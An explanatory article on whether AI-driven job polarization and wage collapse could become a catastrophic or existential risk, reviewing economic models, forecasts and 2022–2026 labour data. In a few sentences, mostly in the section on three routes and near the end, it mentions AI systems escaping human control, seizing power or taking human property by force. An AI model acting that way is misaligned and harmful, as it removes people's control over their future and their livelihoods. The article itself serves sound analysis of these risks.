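# AI-driven labour-market polarization as a catastrophic or existential risk

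## The claim and the terms it uses

Labour-market polarization is a fall in the share of middle-paid jobs while the shares of high-paid and low-paid jobs grow. Economists coined the term in the early 2000s for a change they attributed largely to computers taking over much clerical and factory work. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the subject because AI systems now write, program and analyse, which is work previously left to people. Some writers fear that these systems will split the economy between those who own or control AI and those whose work it replaces. A few rank that split among AI's gravest dangers, alongside engineered pandemics and machines that escape human control. Their claim draws on labour economics and the study of catastrophic risk, and each field uses its main terms in a narrow sense.

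### Polarization and its neighbours

The term comes from *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2004), a study of British employment between 1975 and 1999. At the time, most economists explained technology's effect on work by skill-biased technical change, the idea that new machines raise demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. If this were the only effect, employment would grow faster in better-paid jobs. Goos and Manning started instead from a 2003 proposal by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow fixed rules, but cannot yet replace them in other tasks.

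Machines that take over routine tasks affect middle-paid jobs most, because those jobs tend to involve more routine work. Book-keeping and skilled craft jobs, for example, involve routine tasks that require precision, and they pay middling wages. Filling shelves is low-paid work that almost anyone can do, but it was very difficult for a machine. In the American data that Goos and Manning used, 63 per cent of workers in the middle third of the pay range held jobs with above-average demands for routine mental tasks, a higher proportion than in either the top or the bottom third.

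To test this on Britain, they sorted workers into about 370 occupations and fitted a curve that relates each occupation's growth to its starting pay:

Δn = β₀ + β₁w + β₂w²

Here Δn is the change in the logarithm of employment in an occupation, and w is the logarithm of its median wage at the start. Skill bias alone would make employment growth rise with the wage throughout. Goos and Manning found a negative β₁ and a positive β₂, which make the curve U-shaped. "Lovely" jobs in finance and business services grew fast, "lousy" ones such as care assistant also grew, and clerical and skilled factory jobs shrank. The top grew much more than the bottom, so the average job improved even as the middle shrank. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2006), in *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, found a similar pattern in American employment during the 1990s.

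Several conditions that often accompany polarization, including inequality, can also occur without it. Autor and colleagues show that the gap between high and low American wages widened by 21 log points, or about 23 per cent, between 1979 and 1987. Yet low-skill employment shrank over the 1980s, and employment growth rose almost linearly with skill. When jobs did polarize in the 1990s, the gap between middle and low wages had stopped growing.

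Mass unemployment can occur without job polarization. In April 2020 American unemployment jumped to almost 15 per cent, and the losses fell hardest on waiters, hotel staff and other low-paid workers. Polarization would have increased those workers' share of jobs. In the 1990s, by contrast, jobs polarized while unemployment fell. The labour share, the fraction of national income that people receive for their work, can also fall without polarization. When the oil price doubles, the share drops in an oil-exporting country even if every worker keeps the same job at the same wage. Political polarization has many causes outside the labour market. Northern Ireland in the 1970s, for example, was divided over which state it should belong to.

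Writers who fear a catastrophe usually mean economic polarization, which is broader than a U-shaped curve. It is the separation of a population into richer and poorer groups with few people between, and it includes a split between owners of capital and people who live from work. The difference matters more as machines improve. Under partial automation, machines do some tasks better or more cheaply than people, who are still needed for others, and the remaining jobs can cluster at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Under full automation, machines do nearly every economically valuable task better or more cheaply than people. Few jobs might then remain to polarize, while the division between owners and everyone else could be at its widest.

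### Global catastrophe, existential catastrophe and risk factor

A global catastrophe is worldwide harm, such as many millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover, while an existential catastrophe allows no recovery. In the standard account of existential risk, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a very similar definition, based on the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

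Such a loss can occur without anyone dying early. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists permanent stagnation, the later ruin of a civilization that had good prospects, and "flawed realization", in which humanity develops its technology fully but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. A world order that permanently shut most people out of wealth and power might count as flawed realization, depending on how bad life in it was and whether anyone could ever change it.

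Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why permanence matters so much. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for a billion years. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, over a billion years, makes at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or a hundred million, lives.

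The sum assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one and that the value of lives adds up. Many philosophers dispute these assumptions. Anyone who accepts the sum will care far more about whether economic division could be permanent than about how many people the division kills.

*Existential risk factor*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, follows Ord in defining an existential risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor lowers that probability. The same idea applies to global catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that deep social division kills no one directly but raises a society's chance of a disastrous pandemic from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. If AI has an even chance of dividing a cohesive society in this way, it adds 0.5 × (3 − 2), or half a percentage point, to the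 chance of such a pandemic.

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether this is an existential risk. If unemployment caused by AI led to fifty million early deaths over twenty years, after which governments taxed the machines' owners and rebuilt, it would rank with the worst events in history but would not be existential. If instead nobody died early, but a few thousand owners permanently held all economic and political power while everyone else lived on an allowance they could neither raise nor contest, a follower of Bostrom could still call the outcome an existential catastrophe.

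### The argument from labour participation

The most explicit defence of the claim is *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. "Alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. AI Alignment Forum's index of posts, *Economic Consequences of AGI*, lists the essay under the name Alexander Dean Foster, and it dates from about June 2024, judging by the neighbouring entries. Foster's background is in private equity, hedge funds and software, and the essay carries a disclaimer that it is an informal overview and not rigorous academic research.

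Foster first argues that AI will probably raise productivity, displace workers and lower labour participation. Displacement here means the loss of tasks or jobs to machines, whether or not the worker finds other work. Foster cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund estimate that AI puts 40 per cent of the world's employment at risk. Foster personally estimates a 30 to 50 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause sustained unemployment of about 20 per cent or more within twenty years. New jobs may appear, but Foster expects many of them to require technical skills that most displaced workers lack, and argues that the shock could last for years even if new work eventually made up for the loss.

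Foster then argues that sustained unemployment would cause millions of deaths, a figure based on the researcher Harvey Brenner's work on unemployment and mortality. It would also cause political instability, weaken the institutions that must respond if an AI system goes badly wrong, take money from safety research and foreign aid, and let corporations gain power. Foster concludes that public discussion of alignment should give the economics of AI and labour as much attention as catastrophic and existential risk.

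Foster concedes that the evidence for the second step is far better than the evidence for the first, since nobody has yet observed an economy with advanced AI. If AI does not lower participation, studies of what unemployment does to people are irrelevant to the argument. The last step also has a gap, because the size of a harm does not determine how much more attention it should get. Governments and economists already study jobs on a large scale, and an AI safety researcher who switched to the subject might add little. One commenter on the essay argued that if AI makes the economy bigger, the only possible problem is bad politics, which AI researchers have no special skill in fixing. This objection concerns who should work on the problem and does not show that the danger is any smaller, since bad politics can also kill people.

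A larger problem with using the essay as a case about polarization is that Foster argues mostly from unemployment. Foster treats inequality as a consequence of unemployment and mentions the middle class only once, to say that a strong and educated one would leave a country better placed to handle AI risks. Foster also admits to using unemployment and participation more or less interchangeably, but they are different quantities. The participation rate is the share of the adult population that has a job or is looking for one, so a worker who retires lowers it without becoming unemployed. Foster is also wrong that official unemployment covers only people who receive benefits. The American rate comes from a household survey and includes anyone out of work who is available for work and has recently looked for it. A country could polarize sharply with nearly everyone in work, as Britain's lousy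 and lovely jobs suggest, and estimates of how joblessness affects health would then be of little use in predicting its future.

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, regards the two as basically one issue and expects them to arrive together in likely scenarios. Her argument for extinction starts from the premise that people will build AI that does everything better than humans, and such AI would also put most people out of work. But if the machines that took every job also took control of the world, unemployment would accompany the catastrophe without causing it, and finding people new jobs would not prevent it. For the claim about polarization to hold, the division itself must cause some of the damage.

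### What the economists signed

Concern about AI and jobs reaches well beyond forums. On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers released a statement titled "We Must Act Now". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Korinek was on leave at the AI company Anthropic, where he heads a programme on the economics of transformative AI, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and two days later the number was approaching 2,000.

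Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the four-sentence text in full. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They name one risk, "large-scale job displacement", but also see the prospect of major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

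The statement makes no existential claim. It does not mention extinction, mass death, dictatorship or any permanent loss of power, nor does it mention polarization or inequality. Some signatories went further in their own remarks, but without describing a catastrophe. Agrawal warned in the announcement that AI might "severely" concentrate wealth, depending on how societies redesign their institutions. Daron Acemoglu of MIT wrote that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan for pushing people out of meaningful work.

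As Axios reported, the organisers won such broad support by keeping the wording short and vague. The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked that vagueness, saying that policymakers were being asked to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. He objected to the remedy but granted that AI might have big effects and carry risks. The signatures are good evidence that many leading economists take the possibility of large-scale displacement seriously, but they do not support the further claim that displacement could ruin humanity's future.

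### Three routes from division to catastrophe

That further claim consists of several arguments, which Foster does not separate in the list of consequences. They need different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

In the breakdown route, polarization leads to mass deaths, unrest, dictatorship or war. Partial automation could be enough to start it, because people can lose their livelihoods long before machines can do everything. This route would most naturally end in a global catastrophe, which would be existential only if it caused something irreversible, such as a collapse without recovery or a permanent tyranny.

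On the disempowerment route, people whose work nobody needs permanently lose economic and political power. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or to influence what happens to them. Strikes and withheld taxes give people leverage only while employers and governments depend on them, and something close to full automation could end that dependence. This route differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals seize control from humanity. Researchers call the slow version gradual disempowerment, and it does not require AI systems to seize control. The loss of power could be peaceful and still count as existential if it were both drastic and permanent.

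Lastly, on the risk-factor route, polarization makes catastrophes from other causes more likely. A divided society might trust its institutions less, spend less on defences and cooperate less with other countries, and so be more exposed to a pandemic, a war or an AI takeover. This route requires the least severe polarization, since even a moderate division could shift the odds. It is also the hardest to check, because the catastrophe would have another immediate cause.

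## How AI could divide the labour market

All three routes start from an economy that AI has already divided. Whether AI would divide it, and which groups it would separate, depends on what happens to workers when machines take over part of their work. Economists usually study this with the task model, in which they treat each job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine can do each one more cheaply.

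### What a machine does to wages

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built the version that Goos and Manning later applied to Britain. In it, output Q depends on routine work, which follows explicit rules, and on non-routine work:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

In the formula, R is routine work by people, C is the work of computers, N is non-routine work by people, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. Because R and C are added together, employers do not care whether a person or a computer does a routine task, and they pay people no more for it than a computer would cost. When the price of computing halves, pay for a given amount of routine work halves too. Non-routine workers gain because the formula multiplies routine and non-routine work together. For example, a lawyer who can search every past case in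 seconds does better work per hour. People who can do both kinds of work therefore move out of routine tasks.

Besides displacing workers, a machine that does a task more cheaply makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the work that people still do. Economists call this the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this reinstatement.

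A simple identity shows how the effects add up:

average wage = output per worker × labour share

Suppose every task earns an equal share of national income, and machines increase their share of tasks from 40 to 50 per cent. Labour's share of income then falls from 60 to 50 per cent. A worker who produced $100,000 a year used to earn $60,000 and must now produce $120,000 to earn the same, so wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 20 per cent. If it grows by 10 per cent, the wage falls to $55,000. If one new task for people appears for every two that machines take, labour's share falls only to 55 per cent, and output per worker needs to grow by about 9 per cent to keep wages from falling.

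Whether the economy reaches twenty per cent depends largely on how fast investors can add machines. Suppose that, at the old wages and the old return on capital, machines do the newly automated tasks 30 per cent more cheaply than people did, and that each task's share of spending stays the same. If the stock of machines cannot grow, output per worker rises by only about 1.5 per cent and wages fall by 15 per cent, because machines are scarce and their owners collect the gain. If investors instead keep adding machines until the return on capital is back at its original level, output per worker ends up about 29 per cent higher and wages 7 per cent higher.

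*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from a research institute at Anthropic, sets out three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, without attaching probabilities to them. In the most extreme one, AI performs 30 per cent of the economy's tasks by 2030, and the effect on wages again depends on how readily savers supply capital. Under the paper's main assumption, average wages end up almost 10 per cent higher than they would have been without AI. They end up 30 per cent higher if any amount of capital is available at the old rate of return, and 9 per cent lower if capital is slow to arrive.

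Automation hurts workers most when a machine is barely cheaper than the person it replaces, because the worker loses the job and no one becomes much richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies, and self-service checkouts are a familiar example. Workers also cannot count on new tasks to replace the ones they lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks for them and slower productivity growth.

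### Why computers emptied the middle

The routine tasks that Autor, Levy and Murnane describe include moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line and much of what book-keepers, cashiers and telephone operators did. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque did not count as routine because nobody could write down the rules for doing them, even though most adults find both easy.

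To test the idea, they combined American employment data with the Labor Department's ratings of what more than 12,000 occupations require. They scored each kind of task on a 100-point scale, with the average job in 1960 set at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, routine mental work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, while analytical work rose by 6.8 points and managing and communicating by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s, before computers spread. Industries with more routine work in 1960 also tended to adopt more computers later, although this explained only about a tenth of the differences in adoption between industries.

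The theory explains the decline in middle-paid jobs better than the growth in low-paid ones. In the formula, everyone who leaves routine work moves into analysis or management, and low-paid caring and cleaning jobs do not appear. Explaining the growth that Goos and Manning found in "lousy" jobs requires the further assumption that computers did not automate these jobs and that some displaced workers who could not move into better-paid work took them.

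Workers who lose their jobs to AI and move into lower-paid work can push down pay there, even in jobs that AI does not threaten. Suppose a town has 100 care assistants, and ten book-keepers who lose their jobs all look for care work. If pay must fall by half a per cent for employers to take on 1 per cent more care assistants, it must fall by 5 per cent for them to hire all ten. Economic growth can cancel this out, because richer households buy more care, restaurant meals and cleaning. This may have happened in America in the 1990s, when the share of middle-wage jobs shrank but the gap between middle and low wages stopped widening.

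### AI and well-paid work

Modern AI systems learn from examples, so they can do many tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write down. When Autor, Levy and Murnane wrote, this kind of software was still in development and had played little part in the computer revolution. It now reads handwriting and writes programs, so the line between routine and non-routine work no longer marks the limit of what machines can do, and much of the work they have become able to do is well paid.

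Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those in cognitive occupations, where AI can do some of the tasks, and those in all other occupations, such as construction, where it can do none. Cognitive occupations cover management, the professions, sales and office work. Their results for 2030 are as follows.

| | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
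| Pay in all other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total income from work, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, displaced office workers look for jobs in the other group, but pay there still rises by a third, the opposite of what happened to the care assistants in the example above. Pay rises because the economy needs both kinds of work. AI makes contracts and software cheap, and output grows by a third, but builders and electricians cannot be copied. Their scarcity limits the rest of the economy, so employers bid for them.

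If AI developed this way, the gap between workers and owners would widen even as the gap between a lawyer and an electrician narrowed. In the extreme scenario, almost all the gain goes to capital. Labour-market polarization might reverse while economic polarization grew, so a U-shaped curve of job growth would be the wrong warning sign to look for.

The rise in manual pay depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that everyone within a group earns the same, and that an accountant who retrains as an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. More importantly, it leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If robots could wire houses, electricians would lose the scarcity that raises their pay. The split between lower pay and lost jobs for cognitive workers is also uncertain. If their wages could adjust freely, they would fall by more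 than 42 per cent in the extreme scenario, and unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 per cent.

### Help for novices

AI might also narrow pay gaps within an occupation. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34 per cent more, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks and a random half of them could use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40 per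 cent less time, graders rated their work 18 per cent higher, and the gap between strong and weak writers shrank.

The economist David Autor built a hopeful argument on results like these in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). Autor argues that computers concentrated decisions in the hands of a highly educated elite, but that AI could let many more people do expert work. His model is the nurse practitioner, who with extra training can now diagnose and prescribe, which only doctors used to do. AI could give similar support to people with some training in law, medicine or engineering. Autor presents this as a possibility that depends on how people design and use AI, rather than a forecast.

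The two studies measured how much people produced in jobs they already had, so they could not show how many such jobs would remain or what those jobs would pay. Suppose a support team has ten novices, who each resolve two problems an hour, and ten veterans, who each resolve three. If the assistant makes the novices 34 per cent faster, the veterans' lead shrinks from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. But the team can now resolve 57 problems an hour instead of 50, and if customers have no more problems than before, the company needs about 12 per cent less labour. It also has less reason to pay extra for experience. Pay within the team could become more equal because the veterans earn less, and some novices might lose their jobs.

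AI does not always help the weakest performers most. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser and reported the results in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023). Owners who had been doing well improved, while those who had been doing badly did worse. An assistant that drafts a reply leaves little to the user's judgement, but an owner who asks how to raise sales must choose which suggestions to follow.

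Whether workers gain or lose from AI also depends on which of their tasks it automates. Korinek and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that automating the inexpert tasks in an occupation raises the wage for the remaining work, while automating the expert tasks lowers it. Satellite navigation, for instance, took over the part of a taxi driver's job that needed years of learning, so many more people could compete for the work. By contrast, software that does a surgeon's paperwork does not enable more people to perform surgery. The same change can bear out both Autor's hope and the fear of a hollowed-out profession. When AI lets nurses do more of a doctor's work, nurses may earn more and doctors less.

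### When machines can do everything

So far, there have always been some tasks that only people could do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as economists usually define it, would end this because it could do every task that people can. Korinek and Suh (2024) model the approach to AGI in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, with a frontier of automation that moves up the ranking and only people able to do the tasks above it. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds up the rest, just as a shortage of pilots limits an airline's flights however many aircraft it has.

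With a fixed stock of machines, wages first rise and then fall as the frontier advances. Early automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do, and people become more valuable. Later, displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer remaining tasks. They lose their scarcity altogether when the automated share of tasks reaches

K ÷ (K + L)

where K is the stock of machines and L is the workforce, each measured by how much of a task it can do. If machines have the same capacity as people, this happens when half of all tasks are automated. If they have ten times the capacity, it happens at 91 per cent. From then on some people work alongside machines on the same tasks, and earn what a machine of equal output would earn.

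Wages can fall suddenly. In the example with ten times as much machine capacity, they climb faster and faster until machines do just over 80 per cent of the tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising, since they could be rising faster than ever shortly before a drop. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so in the past because human labour was the bottleneck.

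More machines raise the threshold, so the outcome is a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages rise indefinitely.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before that date, while growth climbs to 18 per cent a year.
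- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last, a burst of automation takes most tasks quickly but leaves some that machines cannot do. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

With the numbers they chose, a collapse leaves the wage about 64 per cent below its starting level. They based the model's dates on a 2023 estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Because these dates are assumptions, the model offers no evidence about when a collapse might come. It shows that wages can collapse while people are still needed for some tasks, and that such a collapse can be temporary.

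The basic model assumes all workers are alike. When Korinek and Suh let them differ in skill and in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking fraction of "superstar" workers earns ever more while automation devalues most of the workforce. This is the sharpest division among workers in any of these models, and it comes before full automation. Society could soften it by reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

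### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In January 2025, Matthew Barnett published the essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* with Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI. Barnett puts the chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, informed by economic theory but not calculated from a model.

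The argument starts from the fact that AGI is in effect a huge supply of new workers. If labour earns 60 per cent of income, equipment and buildings 30 per cent, and land 10 per cent, a standard production function gives

wage ∝ A × L⁻⁰·⁴ × K⁰·³

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers including AIs, K is the stock of equipment and buildings, and the amount of land is fixed. (The shares are chosen for illustration.) If the number of workers grows a thousandfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 per cent. If equipment and buildings also grow a thousandfold, wages fall only by half, and technology that is twice as productive would make up the difference. A crash within 20 years therefore requires AIs to multiply much faster than factories, railways and power stations. Barnett thinks this could happen, because the world's computing power doubles every few years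 and a railway network does not. But AIs would also help to build things and to invent, and Barnett considers it plausible that wages would hold up for many years after AGI arrives.

Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology cannot improve for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution. Hunger set a floor under wages then, because people died when wages fell too low, and the shortage of workers raised wages again. AIs that need less energy than people would remove that floor, since their numbers could keep growing at wages on which people starve. The physical limit makes an eventual fall in wages likely, but it gives little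 evidence about the next hundred years, on which Barnett's second estimate depends.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion, in which wages stop growing but do not crash, and their average ends up higher than before AGI. In this model, AGI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Output becomes the sum of what computers and people produce, so adding computers does not make people less productive. Barnett gets a crash by assuming that production always needs something that investment cannot expand, such as land. The two agree that wages would become a negligible part of total income, which matters more for the division between owners and everyone else than whether wages stagnate or fall.

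### What comparative advantage protects

Some people reply that humans will always have work because of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties gain from trade when each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least other output, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a person can check one form or write 10 lines of code, and an AI can check 10 forms or write 1,000 lines. For each form checked, the AI gives up 100 lines of code and the person gives up only 10, so they can produce more in total if the AI writes code and the person checks forms.

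The principle is correct, and it does show that useful work for people can exist alongside AIs that outperform them at everything. It does not fix what the work pays. Since the AI can check 10 forms an hour, nobody will pay a person more per form than a tenth of the price of an hour of AI time:

person's hourly wage ≤ price of an AI hour ÷ 10

If computing is so scarce that an hour of AI time costs $100, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If an hour of AI time costs $1, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and only the scarcity of AI time differs.

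The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *Economic impact of AI*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research. At that rate, an AI hour that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 after one year and about 60 cents after two, and the person's maximum wage would drop from $10 to 77 cents and then to 6 cents. This rate comes from tests in mathematics, science and games, and may not hold for other work. Buyers may also want the newest models, which can stay expensive while chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the best AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on more efficient models. The world has more than three billion workers, so for the next few years computing looks scarce for the best AI but plentiful for more efficient models.

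The number of AIs can grow as long as someone profits from running another copy, whereas textbook examples of comparative advantage usually involve two countries with fixed populations. AIs also compete with people for land and energy as well as for jobs. A person whose wage stays the same can still become poorer if demand from data centres raises the price of farmland.

If the pay for a job falls low enough, nobody will be employed to do it. The federal minimum wage in the United States is $7.25 an hour, so an employer could legally offer the form-checking job at $10 an hour but not at 10 cents. Even without a legal minimum, few people would commute for 10 cents an hour, and an employer who has to train and supervise them might not want them even for free. Comparative advantage therefore does not guarantee that people looking for work will find it.

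Customers' preference for human workers protects pay better. If parents insist on a human teacher, an AI lesson is a different product, so its price does not strictly limit the teacher's pay. Barnett's essay for Epoch AI lists such preferences among the factors that could keep wages up, along with regulation and distrust of AI managers. The number of people who could live from such work depends on what share of their income other people, including the owners of AI, would spend on it.

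### Income without wages

Low wages do not have to mean poverty. In *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence. They still expect it to make most people vastly better off, because people also receive income from investments and other sources, and goods would become cheap and plentiful. Their company would profit from this future, but they are right to distinguish wages from income, since many retired people live well without a job.

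Owning property helps people when wages fall, because the machines that depress wages also make other property more productive. A farmer with 50 hectares could rent cheap robots to work the land, and might earn more than before even if nobody would pay for the farmer's own labour. Someone with shares in AI or energy companies would gain directly from the AI boom.

Replacing wages with investment income would take a lot of capital, however. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns $40,000 at $20 an hour, but only $200 at 10 cents an hour. At an annual return of 8.3 per cent, the return on capital in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, this person would need about $480,000 in investments to replace the lost income. Few people have that much. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of the world's adults owned about 2 per cent of its wealth. Unless governments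 taxed the owners of capital or gave everyone a share of it, full automation would divide people mainly by what they owned when it began.

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether this loss of earning power could lead to an existential catastrophe. Some see it as the root of the danger because needing human work gives AIs or their owners a reason to keep people alive and bargain with them, and that reason disappears when people can no longer compete. Others reply that people who own land and resources can live off them without being competitive at anything, so losing wages alone cannot doom humanity. They see the real danger as AIs taking human property by force, which they consider a different problem from unemployment.

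The reply is stronger for humanity as a whole than for individuals. It depends on property rights surviving, which is a political question, and it does not apply to people who own no property. A collapse in wages could leave billions of them dependent on others while humanity grew richer overall.

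## What labour-market data show so far

By late 2026, economists had nearly four years of data to test whether AI had begun to divide workers, as theory suggests it could. They usually count from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the evidence comes from American payrolls and household surveys, though one of the most detailed studies is Danish. Total employment has held up, but hiring for office jobs has weakened, particularly for young people. Researchers disagree about how much of that weakness is due to AI.

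### Steady totals

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Fourteen months later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Unemployment stood at 4.2 per cent in June 2026. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

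Anthropic's records of how people use its model give only a partial picture of who uses AI, and the company has a commercial interest in what the public believes about AI's effect on jobs. A calm labour market in 2026 does not refute Amodei's warning, because the five years it covers run until May 2030.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, similarly found in 2025 that the shares of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely moved since ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. It also found no sign that a growing share of the unemployed came from exposed jobs. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in an update of 14 October 2026 the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

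National totals can hide large changes in small groups. Suppose people in their early twenties make up 8 per cent of the workforce and half of them have jobs exposed to AI. If a fifth of those jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by only 0.8 per cent, which ordinary job growth could easily offset.

The totals might also be steady because firms have only begun to use AI. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the Texas firms surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in May 2026 said they used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier. But a firm can use AI without reorganizing any work around it, so the share of firms using it is a poor measure of how much labour it replaces.

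### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of a change, using records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks, and divides the ranking into fifths.

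From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth and by 6 per cent in the whole sample.

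The effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over, but this pattern fades with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people work with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and textbook knowledge is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

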